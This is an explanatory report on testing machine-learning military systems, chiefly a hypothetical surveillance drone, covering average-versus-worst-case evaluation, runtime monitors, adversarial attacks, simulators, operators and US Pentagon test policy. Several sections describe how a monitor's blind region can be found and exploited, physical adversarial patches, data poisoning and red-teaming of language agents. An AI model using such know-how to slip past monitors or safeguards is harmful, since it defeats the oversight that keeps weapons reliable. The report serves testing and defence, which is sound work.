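A runtime monitor must first be able to tell when the model is untrustworthy. The experiment on rotated digits by Cody and colleagues suggests how hard this is. At a rotation of 45 degrees, a monitor that rejected every image with a pair of factor values never seen together in training would have rejected 17 per cent of the images but caught only about a quarter of the errors. The other errors occurred on images whose pairs of values had all appeared in training. The model's own confidence may be no better a guide, as with KataGo.

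Switching must also be quick and reliable in both directions. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres during a half-second delay. If the haze fluctuates around the monitor's threshold, the drone may keep switching back and forth, which could be dangerous if the output steers it.

The fallback has to perform adequately in the cases where the system uses it, which are likely to be harder than average. A simple detector that finds 70 per cent of vehicles overall might find only 40 per cent in the haze that made the monitor switch. If the detector uses the same camera as the model, a dirty lens can disable both.

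Testers also have to look for harmful interactions between parts that work well separately. For example, if the fallback slows the drone down to get clearer images, the drone would spend longer in the haze that triggered the fallback and might run out of power before it got through.

When the fallback is a person, attention, fatigue, response time and bias also matter. The whole arrangement must work within the available power and cooling, which may be limited on a small drone that has to run two models and a monitor.

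### The monitor's own average and worst case

Suppose the drone's position estimate is wrong by 500 metres throughout its failure region, which covers 729 in every million missions, and that a monitor catches 90 per cent of these errors but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good outputs. The monitor reduces large errors from 729 to about 73 per million missions, but it also raises about 50,000 false alarms, or 76 for every error it catches. A human operator would soon be tempted to ignore the alarms. If the drone instead falls back on the simple detector that finds 70 per cent of vehicles, the false alarms lower its average detection rate from 94 to about 93 per cent.

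The monitor's two rates are averages over the operational profile, so testers can estimate them with planned experiments or random trials if they have enough examples of bad outputs. But the monitor may be more likely to catch some errors than others. With a 90 per cent detection rate, it might catch every error except those where haze is between 0.55 and 0.58, which is a tenth of the failure region. In that range, the drone would still be wrong by 500 metres every time.

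The monitor would then have made failures ten times rarer without reducing the largest error. Random testing would also need about 41,000 trials, up from 4,100, for a 95 per cent chance of hitting the remaining failure region. An enemy who found that region could exploit it repeatedly.

Testers therefore need to red-team the model and monitor together. They can set an automated search to give high severity scores only to cases where the model makes a large error and the monitor raises no alarm. The search is easier if the monitor applies a simple rule to a few measurements, because testers can read the thresholds in its code. A learned monitor may have hidden failure regions of its own.

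## Which failures matter in operation?

A thorough search of the drone's model and monitor could find hundreds of failures, and no programme has the time or money to fix them all. One can also reasonably argue for putting little effort into worst cases.

### The case against chasing worst cases

Any complex system fails on some absurd input. The Department of Defense guidebook says that some of a model's worst errors will occur in conditions that are rare in operation and will pose a tolerable risk, but that others may occur at moments critical to the mission.

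The drone's failure region looks tolerable. In 1,000 missions with one vehicle each, the drone misses about 60 vehicles for ordinary reasons and fewer than one because of the region. Raising the ordinary detection rate by one percentage point would prevent more than ten times as many misses as removing the region would.

Delaying the drone's deployment also leads to missed vehicles. Suppose the drone would replace a method that finds 85 per cent of vehicles, and that its users look for 1,000 vehicles a month. Each month of delay would then add about 89 missed vehicles, as many as the failure region would cause in nearly 11 years.

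This argument now has official backing. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, told its leading AI projects to have users demonstrate a first version within six months. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a memo, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also said that the department now treats barriers in test and evaluation as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

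Some of the best-known worst cases are also hard to cause in war. For a RAND report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) attached patterned patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. They had full knowledge of the detectors, and in digital tests the attack cut detection almost to zero. In the real footage, the patches stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Hiding an object from a distant surveillance aircraft might require patches the size of football fields.

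Zhang and colleagues add that even if an attack fooled the detector on 99 per cent of video frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that correct detections are spread evenly over time, but the detector may fail on nearly all the frames from a single pass.

### When an enemy chooses the conditions

The conditions in the drone's failure region are rare only if nobody tries to create them. An enemy who learned of the region could partly cover vehicles with branches, park them among clutter, lay smoke and move at the right hour, but would find the drone's range and viewing angle much harder to control. With the other four factors set, a vehicle is in the region whenever range and viewing angle both fall between 0.55 and 0.85. The probability of this is 0.3² = 9 per cent, up from 0.07 per cent.

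Suppose the developers can remove the region by retraining, but doing so lowers detection everywhere else from 94 to 92 per cent. The table shows how many vehicles in 1,000 the drone would miss.

| What the enemy controls | Region left in place | Region removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 80 |
| Clutter and cover | 68 | 80 |
| Clutter, cover, smoke and time of day | 145 | 80 |
| All six factors | 1,000 | 80 |

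Tests under natural conditions would favour leaving the region alone. Retraining is better once more than about 2.1 per cent of vehicles are in the region. An enemy who can control four factors would reach that level by controlling them for about 23 per cent of its vehicles. The comparison assumes that retraining doesn't create a new region elsewhere.

The enemy also has to know how to cause the failure. Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge helps, using a simple classifier of small photographs that was 73 per cent accurate before they attacked it.

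| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Secrecy protected the model by only ten points. But these attacks changed the pixels directly, which an enemy can't normally do to a drone's camera images. The National Academies conclude that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems. They also warn that an attack developed on a more accessible model may work on the real one, and that camouflage requires no access. An enemy with access to the network may have easier options. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than inputs mathematically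 designed to fool the model.

Cost also limits attacks, though sometimes only weakly. Zhang and colleagues simulated foot-wide corner reflectors, which are cheap and show up as bright spots on radar images. Adding them to vehicles cut a detector's score for finding and identifying vehicles from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored the score to 56 per cent.

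The reflectors are therefore a poor long-term tactic, but only once the defender has noticed them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software update can take hours, whereas noticing the attack depends on luck and on how often someone checks. If a red team thinks of reflectors before the enemy does, the defender doesn't have to rely on luck to discover the problem.

### When every copy fails at once

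An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or together. Sparrow and colleagues warn that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly across a whole force at once.

Suppose 100 drones fly on each mission, and consider only failures caused by the region. The drones might meet unrelated conditions, or they might all meet the same conditions, in which case either all of them fail or none do.

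| Drones that fail | Unrelated conditions | Same conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.97% | 99.93% |
| 1 | 6.78% | 0 |
| 2 to 99 | 0.25% | 0 |
| All 100 | Effectively 0 | 0.07% |

The average is 0.07 failures per mission in both cases, but the standard deviation is ten times larger when the drones share conditions. A force that flew ten such missions a day would lose the use of all 100 drones about once every four and a half months. If the drones' conditions were unrelated, this would never happen in practice.

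On real missions, drones flying together share the same haze and darkness, but not the same range, viewing angle or clutter around each vehicle. If haze and darkness are the only conditions they share, the chance that two or more fail on the same mission is about 1.8 per cent, seven times the chance if their conditions were unrelated, but a failure of all 100 is still practically impossible. An enemy who hides every vehicle in the same way would make the drones' conditions more alike.

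The same problem affects backups. A second drone that runs the same model and looks from the same place adds no protection, because the chance that the region causes both drones to miss a vehicle is still 0.07 per cent. If the drones failed independently, that chance would be about one in two million. Using a different model or sensor on the second drone might add some protection.

### From a model's error to a system's failure

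A wrong output doesn't always do harm. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* counts an attack as a system-level success only if the model's error affects later components and makes the whole system fail, a definition that the 2024 taxonomy applies to cars but that would suit weapons equally well. For each failure that a search finds, testers therefore need to ask:

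1. Can the condition physically occur?
2. Does the simulator represent it well enough?
3. Does the failure recur in live trials?
4. Does the rest of the system, or the operator, catch it?
5. What harm follows if nobody does?

A model can fail often without causing the whole system to fail. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs with patterns that earlier researchers had designed to hide the signs from detectors. The best attack fooled its detector 71 per cent of the time. When the researchers fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking, the car never ran a stop sign.

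The attacks worked mostly at long range. By the time the car had to brake, it had already detected the sign and was tracking it. Each attack had only 30 runs, so the true violation rate could still have been as high as about 10 per cent. More importantly, when the researchers redesigned the attacks to target the whole car rather than just its detector, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

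Tests on real cars also had mixed results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, using four commercial car models. Twenty-eight had no effect, but the other two worked every time. One likely reason most of the attacks failed is that the cars keep a sign in memory once they detect it, until they pass it.

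Memory of this kind helps against some errors and makes others worse. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign has to succeed on all ten, so if it works 90 per cent of the time on each, it succeeds overall only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). An attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once, so if it works 10 per cent of the time on each chance, it succeeds overall 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A drone that stored its detections would miss fewer vehicles, but if it mistook a bus for a target once, it could keep treating the bus as a target.

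### Simulators and live trials

A failure found in simulation may be caused by a fault in the simulator. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports eight track runs with a real car, covering two scenarios that had failed in simulation. Five of the eight runs were unsafe, including one in which the car braked, inched forward and hit the test pedestrian. Of the runs predicted from simulation to be safe or marginally safe, 93.3 per cent were safe on the track.

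The simulator was useful for choosing live tests, but five out of eight is compatible with a true rate from about 24 to 91 per cent. Individual runs also differed a lot from the predictions. In one scenario, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian instead of the predicted 5.85. In another, the closest distance ranged from 3 to 14 metres between runs.

Testers can filter out some false failures by using several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This removes failures caused by the quirks of any one simulator, but it could also discard a real failure that only the most realistic simulator can reproduce.

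Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test self-driving systems, said that a simulator suitable for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce. A simulator with accurate flight dynamics but unrealistic haze would be useless for finding the drone's failure region. The engineers also described compressing models to fit the vehicle's computer, then testing them again in simulation. Testers who skip the second round may be studying a different model from the one that will be deployed.

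Simulators also miss failures. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) tested neural networks with a small physical car and found that some failures appeared only in the real world. It recommends running live trials of scenarios that passed in simulation, starting with those in which the model was least certain. A programme that used all its live trials to confirm simulated failures would miss the failures its simulator can't produce.

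Brittleness makes live trials harder to interpret, because a flight may not recreate the exact input that failed. If a condition causes the drone to fail in 30 per cent of live trials, testers need nine flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, so one successful flight doesn't show that the simulated failure was false. Testers should report a failure rate and keep the camera images so they can run the same images through the model again.

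### Will the operator catch it?

Many military systems rely on a person to correct the machine's mistakes. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) says that testers don't generally check effectively whether the person does so. The share of errors the operator catches can matter more than the model's accuracy. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time and its operator catches a fifth of its errors, the two together are right 96 per cent of the time. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time, with an operator who catches four-fifths of its errors, reaches 98 per cent.

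*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Most then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice by eye, civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9 per cent of trials. Those trials included many in which the advice was right, so the other 91 per cent doesn't measure how often civilians caught errors.

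The cadets changed their answers just over half as often as the civilians. They did so more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets better judged when to trust the adviser. But the cadets had scored 77 per cent during practice and the civilians 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so the cadets may have needed less advice.

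Rare errors are probably the hardest to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more mistakes when their automated aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) studied this effect in people labelling medical images and found that showing them a more balanced mix of cases in feedback reduced the misses. Practice with similar feedback might help drone operators. Because people miss more when errors are rare, testers who make the model fail in half of an operator's trials will probably overestimate how many errors the operator would catch in service.

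Operators can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

### Ranking the failures

Testers can combine plausibility, detectability and consequence into a rough score by multiplying how often a failure occurs, the share of cases that nobody catches in time, and the harm each uncaught failure does. The table uses invented figures for the drone and counts one missed vehicle as one unit of harm.

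| Failure | Cases per 1,000 missions | Share not caught | Harm per case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss in the region, enemy controls four factors | 90 | 100% | 1 | 90 |
| Civilian bus reported as a military vehicle | 0.5 | 10% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Ordinary miss | 60 | 50% | 1 | 30 |
| Miss in the region, no enemy action | 0.7 | 100% | 1 | 0.7 |

The rarest failure ranks second because it does so much harm. The ranking depends on guesses. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the enemy will exploit the region, the top-ranked failure's score falls to about 23, below the score for ordinary misses. Commanders and lawyers, rather than testers, should decide how much worse it is to strike a bus than to miss a vehicle. The score also counts losing 100 drones one at a time the same as losing 100 at once, so failures that could disable a whole force need a separate list.

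A ranking shows what to fix first, but not when the system is safe enough to use. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that governments should set that threshold through democratic deliberation, as they did for nuclear power, rather than leave it to AI developers who invoke an arms race. It cites an existing engineering scale for how often a safety function may fail when needed, from 1 to 10 per cent at the loosest level to 0.001 to 0.01 per cent at the strictest. On that scale, the natural rate of the drone's failure region, 0.07 per cent, falls in the second-strictest level, while the 9 per cent that an enemy could produce falls in the loosest.

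Khlaaf and Myers West also answer the argument for speed. They argue that unreliable AI could cause military mistakes and give adversaries new weaknesses to exploit, so rushing it into service may itself put the United States at a disadvantage. This reply is strong if the new system is fragile and the old one works, but it is weaker if the old method misses 15 per cent of vehicles, because a threshold that neither system meets can't be used to choose between them while testing continues.

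## How can both kinds of test fit into one programme, and what is done now?

Random or planned trials measure the drone's average performance, and a search finds failures that those trials miss. A team that runs both in one programme can use the trials as a starting point for the search, and can check that repairing a failure hasn't lowered average performance.

### A workable sequence

1. The team freezes the model and writes down the operational profile, the domain to search and the largest tolerable error of each type.
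2. It runs simulated cases drawn at random from the profile, and a smaller number of live flights drawn in the same way, to estimate the average.
3. It starts a search from the simulated cases with the highest severity scores.
4. It flies the most serious failures that the search found, along with some cases that the model passed in simulation.
5. The developers retrain the model or add a monitor, or commanders restrict when crews may use the drone.
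6. The team repeats the first four steps with new cases.

The choice of test points in step 2 affects the search in step 3. The drone's outlines get worse in a zone around its failure region, and 320 random simulated cases would include about 15 from that zone. If the search starts from the worst of these, it needs at most 12 more runs. Without them it needed 112, because it had to begin with 100 of its own. The 32-point half-fraction would not help, because all its points are at corners, outside the zone. A team that wants a factorial design should add random or space-filling points.

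Step 6 needs new cases because the developers may have trained the model on the old ones. Suppose the search found 40 failures, all with haze between 0.55 and 0.65, and retraining fixed only that part of the region. The retrained model passes all 40 old cases but still fails in the other two-thirds of the region. Ten new cases drawn at random from the whole region would almost certainly reveal this, since the chance that all ten fall in the repaired part is 1 in 59,049. But testers can draw such cases only if they mapped the region before the repair. They should also withhold some of the failures from the developers.

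In the United States, contractors, developmental testers and operational testers would each run part of this sequence. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) that these groups have different objectives and test at different levels of realism, which makes their results hard to combine. The government may lack access to a contractor's training data, and security rules may prevent it from sharing its own.

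GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies largely left out leading practices for the two types of programme that account for most spending on weapons. These practices include involving testers early, testing repeatedly and using digital twins (detailed computer models of a system).

### Dividing the budget

Suppose the team can make 400 live flights. Using all of them to measure average performance would give a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points. With 320 flights the margin would be 2.6 points, and with 200 it would be 3.3. The last 80 flights therefore make the estimate only slightly more precise. The team could instead use 72 of them to test eight suspected failures nine times each. Nine flights give a 96 per cent chance of reproducing, at least once, a failure that occurs in 30 per cent of flights. The remaining eight flights could test cases that the model passed in simulation.

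Simulated runs are cheaper, so the team can run many more random cases. Out of 5,000 runs, it might use 4,100 for random cases, which gives a 95 per cent chance of hitting the failure region even if its edges are sharp. The model will miss the vehicle in about 250 of these runs, nearly all for ordinary reasons. To identify any misses caused by the failure region, the team repeats each miss three times with new images of the same conditions. Only about 1 in 4,600 ordinary misses would be followed by three more, but in the failure region all three repeats will be misses. The repeats take about 750 runs, and the remaining 150 are enough to follow 12 slopes for 12 runs each.

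This plan assumes that ordinary misses are scattered at random among images of the same conditions. The plan would also probably overlook a much smaller region. If the region's sides were 0.1 long instead of 0.3, the random runs would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of hitting it. If a slow simulator allowed only 500 runs, the chance of hitting even the original region would be at most 31 per cent, and the team would have to rely mainly on following slopes.

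### Can one adaptive plan do both jobs?

The plan for 5,000 simulated runs is partly adaptive, because the team uses the random results to choose the later runs, but only the random runs count towards the average. Testers who want to use every trial both to estimate the average and to search for the worst cases can choose cases by a random rule with known probabilities and weight the results accordingly, as in importance sampling. Simply pooling random and searched trials would bias the average.

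Suppose the team suspects that something is wrong in the zone around the failure region, but isn't sure. For each of 320 trials it flips a coin. On heads it draws the conditions from the operational profile, and on tails it draws them from the part of the profile that lies in the zone. Let f(x) be the density of condition x under the profile and q(x) its density under the second rule. Each result then has the weight

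f(x) / [½f(x) + ½q(x)].

The weight is never more than 2, so a single surprising failure can't dominate the estimate. Statisticians call this defensive importance sampling. The table compares it with ordinary random sampling.

| Plan for 320 trials | Margin of error for the average | Chance of hitting the region in the suspected zone | Chance of hitting an equally large region elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
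| All from the profile | 2.6 points | 21% | 21% |
| Half from the profile, half from the zone | 3.7 points | 93% | 11% |

The mixed plan is much more likely to hit the suspected region. But its average is only about as precise as one from 160 random trials, and the team is about half as likely to find a region that it didn't suspect. The plan therefore suits a team that has a definite suspicion, for example because the training data contain few hazy images. It doesn't replace a search that uses the latest results to choose each case, because testers usually can't weight that search's results.

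### Measures between the mean and the maximum

A buyer may want a single figure that reflects bad outcomes without depending entirely on the worst one. A common choice is the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, which financial analysts call expected shortfall or conditional value at risk. The table shows this average for the imaginary systems that estimate a target's position. The 95th percentile is the error that a system stays within 95 per cent of the time.

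| System | Mean error | 95th percentile | Average of worst 5% | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 m | 2.9 m | 2.95 m | 3 m |
| B | 2 m | 1 m | 21 m | 101 m |
| B, with a narrower band and a larger error | 2 m | 1 m | 21 m | 1,001 m |

The 95th percentile makes System B look better than System A, as did the measure that ignored the worst 1 per cent of ranges. The average of the worst 5 per cent correctly shows that B is riskier. But it doesn't distinguish an error of 101 metres on 1 per cent of missions from an error of 1,001 metres on 0.1 per cent. The difference could matter a great deal if the larger error puts a shell in a different village.

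The tail average is also hard to measure. With 320 random trials, testers would average the 16 largest errors. For the system in the bottom row, there is a 73 per cent chance that no trial falls in the narrow band, and the testers would then report 1 metre instead of 21. If exactly one trial fell in the band, they would report 63.5 metres. The tail average also depends on the operational profile, so it is a poor guide to performance against an enemy who chooses the conditions.

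Testers can also divide conditions into groups, such as types of terrain, and report the average for the worst group. This would have exposed the ten vehicle types that Shaya's radar models usually got wrong. But testers have to define the groups in advance, and the drone's failure region would barely lower the average for haze or clutter alone. Small groups can also score badly by chance. If the team splits 320 trials equally among ten groups, and the true detection rate is 94 per cent in every group, the worst group will score about 87 per cent on average.

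### What a test report should contain

None of these figures can replace a list of failures, so a report needs both, along with enough detail about the search for readers to judge what it could have missed. A summary for the drone might look like this, with invented results for the failure search:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Version | Model 3, unchanged throughout the test |
| Average detection rate | 94%, with a 95% interval of 91.4 to 96.6%, from 320 live flights drawn from the operational profile |
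| Failure region 1 | All six factors between 0.55 and 0.85; no detections in 30 simulated cases or 9 live flights |
| How often region 1 occurs | 0.07% of missions naturally; 9% if an enemy controls four factors |
| Search effort | 5,000 simulated runs, then two red teams working independently for two weeks each |
| Search sensitivity | Red teams found 16 of 20 planted faults |
| Not tested | Snow, dirty lenses, enemy access to the model |

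The table gives no overall failure rate for the searched cases, because that rate would depend on where the team searched. A commander can use the list to avoid known dangers, and the next test team can see which parts of the domain need more work.

### What US policy requires

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers two sets of test data. Developers and testers share the first so that they evaluate the model consistently. Operational testers keep the second from the developers. This independent set must represent real operations, share no examples with the other data, and include both familiar and new kinds of example. Testers should expand it over time.

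The manual also covers searching for failures. Live-fire tests must include attacks such as data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data used to build or test a model, and evasion, in which an enemy tries to deceive the finished system. Testers must combine simulation with live systems to explore failures safely. The manual also suggests checking which interactions between features are missing from a data set, a check similar to the combinatorial coverage that Lanus and colleagues measure.

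But the manual doesn't call for the separate worst-case figure that the Department of Defense recommends in its February 2025 guidebook. The manual's example metrics for test plans are accuracy, precision and recall, which are all averages. Test agencies must decide for themselves how much testing is adequate.

The manual's most important gap is that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". The department intends to add them when test procedures mature. Until then, a weapon trained by reinforcement learning, as KataGo was, would fall outside the manual, even though KataGo is the best example of a failure going unnoticed through years of good results.

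This exclusion apparently still stands. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no revision of the manual between December 2024 and April 2026. But the log also omits the manual's original release, so it may be incomplete.

New test methods may result from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, which gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and an annual review of the directive on autonomous weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls the memorandum's standard precise, but notes that a standard's value depends on the means of verifying it.

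In 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence defined test and evaluation as collecting and analysing evidence to understand systems, improve them, and assure that they are safe and fit for purpose. Richard and colleagues adopt this definition. It covers searching for failures, which helps developers improve a system even if it can't produce a failure rate. The definition doesn't settle how to divide a budget between searching for failures and measuring average performance.

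### Testing again after an update

Under the US manual, a programme manager must set criteria for when a change to a fielded system requires more testing. Testers must also support monitoring that detects when incoming data have drifted and allows crews to return to an earlier version. Practice may fall short of this. Three of the ten officials GAO surveyed for its October 2026 report didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ.

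A small loss in average performance takes many trials to detect. Suppose retraining removes the drone's failure region but lowers its detection rate from 94 to 92 per cent. If the team tests each version in separate random trials, it needs about 2,550 trials of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It needs far fewer if it runs both versions on the same recorded images. If 3 per cent of the vehicles are detected only by the old version and 1 per cent only by the new one, about 780 images are enough.

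Neither version can have trained on those images, and repeated use makes even a secret test set less reliable. Suppose developers submit 20 versions that are equally good but make different mistakes, and testers report each version's score on the same 320 images. The best-scoring version will look more than two percentage points better than it is, through luck alone. Expanding the independent test set, as the manual instructs, helps with this, particularly if testers also retire old images.

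Old failures are still worth replaying, because a new version that fails on them clearly needs more work. The team can automate these replays and the comparison on recorded images to run after every update. The Pentagon is moving in this direction with its September 2026 software policy, which connects operational evaluation to the automated systems that build and deliver new versions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. A new search for failures is harder to fit into that process, since it may take weeks and has no obvious stopping point. One compromise is to run a short automated search after every update and a full red-team campaign after major changes.

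### When the system works in language

The manual excludes generative AI, but the Pentagon is already using it in systems that advise commanders. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues note that the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

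Richard and colleagues examine whether testers could keep such a promise. Confidence in a system requires a claim about how it behaves, evidence from tests, and an argument that the test results apply to the system in service. They think the argument is the weak point for agents. A team can run thousands of tests and satisfy every official requirement, yet still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

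Testers can calculate the size of a failure region for the drone because they describe the drone's conditions with six factors. An agent's input might be any combination of reports, messages and search results, some written by the enemy, so testers can't say what share of the possibilities they have searched.

Errors can also build up, because each of an agent's outputs becomes the input for its next step. If a task takes 50 steps and an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it completes only 61 per cent of tasks without a mistake. Some mistakes may be harmless, and the agent may correct others, but one early error could ruin everything that follows. Testers therefore have to judge the whole sequence of actions, including which tools the agent used and what it passed to other agents.

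Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can't currently support broad claims about such systems but may be able to support narrower ones as methods mature. One approach is to limit the mission, for example by letting an agent summarise reports from six approved databases but not search elsewhere. Testers can then draw tasks from that mission to estimate average performance. They can also build strict limits into the surrounding software, such as a rule that blocks any order without a human's approval. Red-teamers can try to get around the rule, and engineers can check its code in the usual way.

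To measure how much an agent's behaviour varies, testers have to repeat tasks, resetting its memory each time. With a fixed number of runs, this means testing fewer tasks, which makes the average less precise. Suppose testers use 320 runs to try 40 tasks eight times each. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the average is only as precise as one from about 71 independent runs. With a success rate of 94 per cent, the margin of error would be 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 320 independent runs. A better plan might be to run most tasks once and repeat only a few.

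Some evidence will be available only after deployment, and an agent that keeps memories may change without an official update. Richard and colleagues therefore suggest specifying when test evidence expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For instance, a commander might have to stop using an agent after 60 days unless testers renew their approval. The recommendations are based on a review of existing practices and illustrative scenarios, and haven't been tried on a fielded command system.

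In a Pentagon red-teaming pilot that ended around the start of 2025, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three language models for summarising medical notes and giving medical advice. They found over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to Healthcare IT News' *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. These findings are useful as a list of problems to investigate, but judging how safe the models were, or which was best, would also require the number of attempts, the share of findings that were duplicates and the harm each could cause.

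### Who will do the testing?

DOT&E issued the manual and would be expected to extend it to generative AI, but the office has lost much of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to eliminate functions that the law doesn't require. A June 2026 GAO report lists 89 authorised civilian positions across the office's divisions before the order, 30 immediately afterwards and 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 positions, 20 of them vacant.

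The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), but in some cases DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary. By February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster acquisition route called the middle tier, according to a Defense News article of the same title.

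DOT&E staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, some in fields they didn't know well, which made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented problems. GAO also found that a halt in a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months. But it said the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. GAO's findings cover weapons in general. The effect could be worse for ML-enabled systems, since they need repeated testing and unusual expertise, but GAO didn't measure this.

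The office responsible for AI policy is also understaffed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports that the department had 378 uses of AI in February. At that time its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten positions, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. The council that coordinates this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

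Meanwhile, the pressure to deploy quickly has increased. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War set a goal of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It listed testing and certification among possible "blockers" and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, possibly including parts of the manual. A month is very little time for the full sequence of tests. If a team completed 20 trials per working day, 400 trials would take four weeks, leaving almost no time for repairs.

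Supporters of the strategy argue that experience in the field is a better test. The strategy is to give AI to operators, gather feedback within days and update systems faster than an enemy can adapt. In an October 2026 letter describing the Pentagon's new approach to autonomous weapons, Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

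This argument has merit, because field use samples the true operational profile, including conditions that planners forgot, such as snow. It might also quickly reveal that a simulator is wrong. But someone has to know the right answer to count mistakes. A crew can see that a drone has crashed, but may never learn about the vehicles it failed to detect. Exercises make counting easier because organisers know where they put the targets. They are also a safer place to discover errors such as a drone mistaking buses for tanks.

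Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, accept that many of the barriers to using AI were overdue for removal. But they argue that the Pentagon hasn't built enough capacity to evaluate what it deploys, and that operators will stop using models whose failure modes nobody has identified. They say the Pentagon also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its leading AI projects. They criticise the June presidential memorandum for not saying which office is responsible for ensuring that AI is reliable. The memorandum specifies who must submit test methods, but not who must apply them to each system.

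Better tools could relieve some of this pressure. In early 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies to propose a common system for evaluating AI from any supplier. According to Peck, the system should measure performance against mission-specific benchmarks and compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together. It should also simulate poor network connections and run automated red-teaming.

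Such a system could put both kinds of test in one place and make them much easier to repeat for every new model. How well it finds worst cases will depend on how the red-teaming works. The request mentions running "adversarial prompts and attack patterns", which a supplier could satisfy with a fixed library of known attacks. Defended versions of KataGo resisted known attacks but still lost to new ones, so the Pentagon would need to require software that adapts its attacks to each model's answers.
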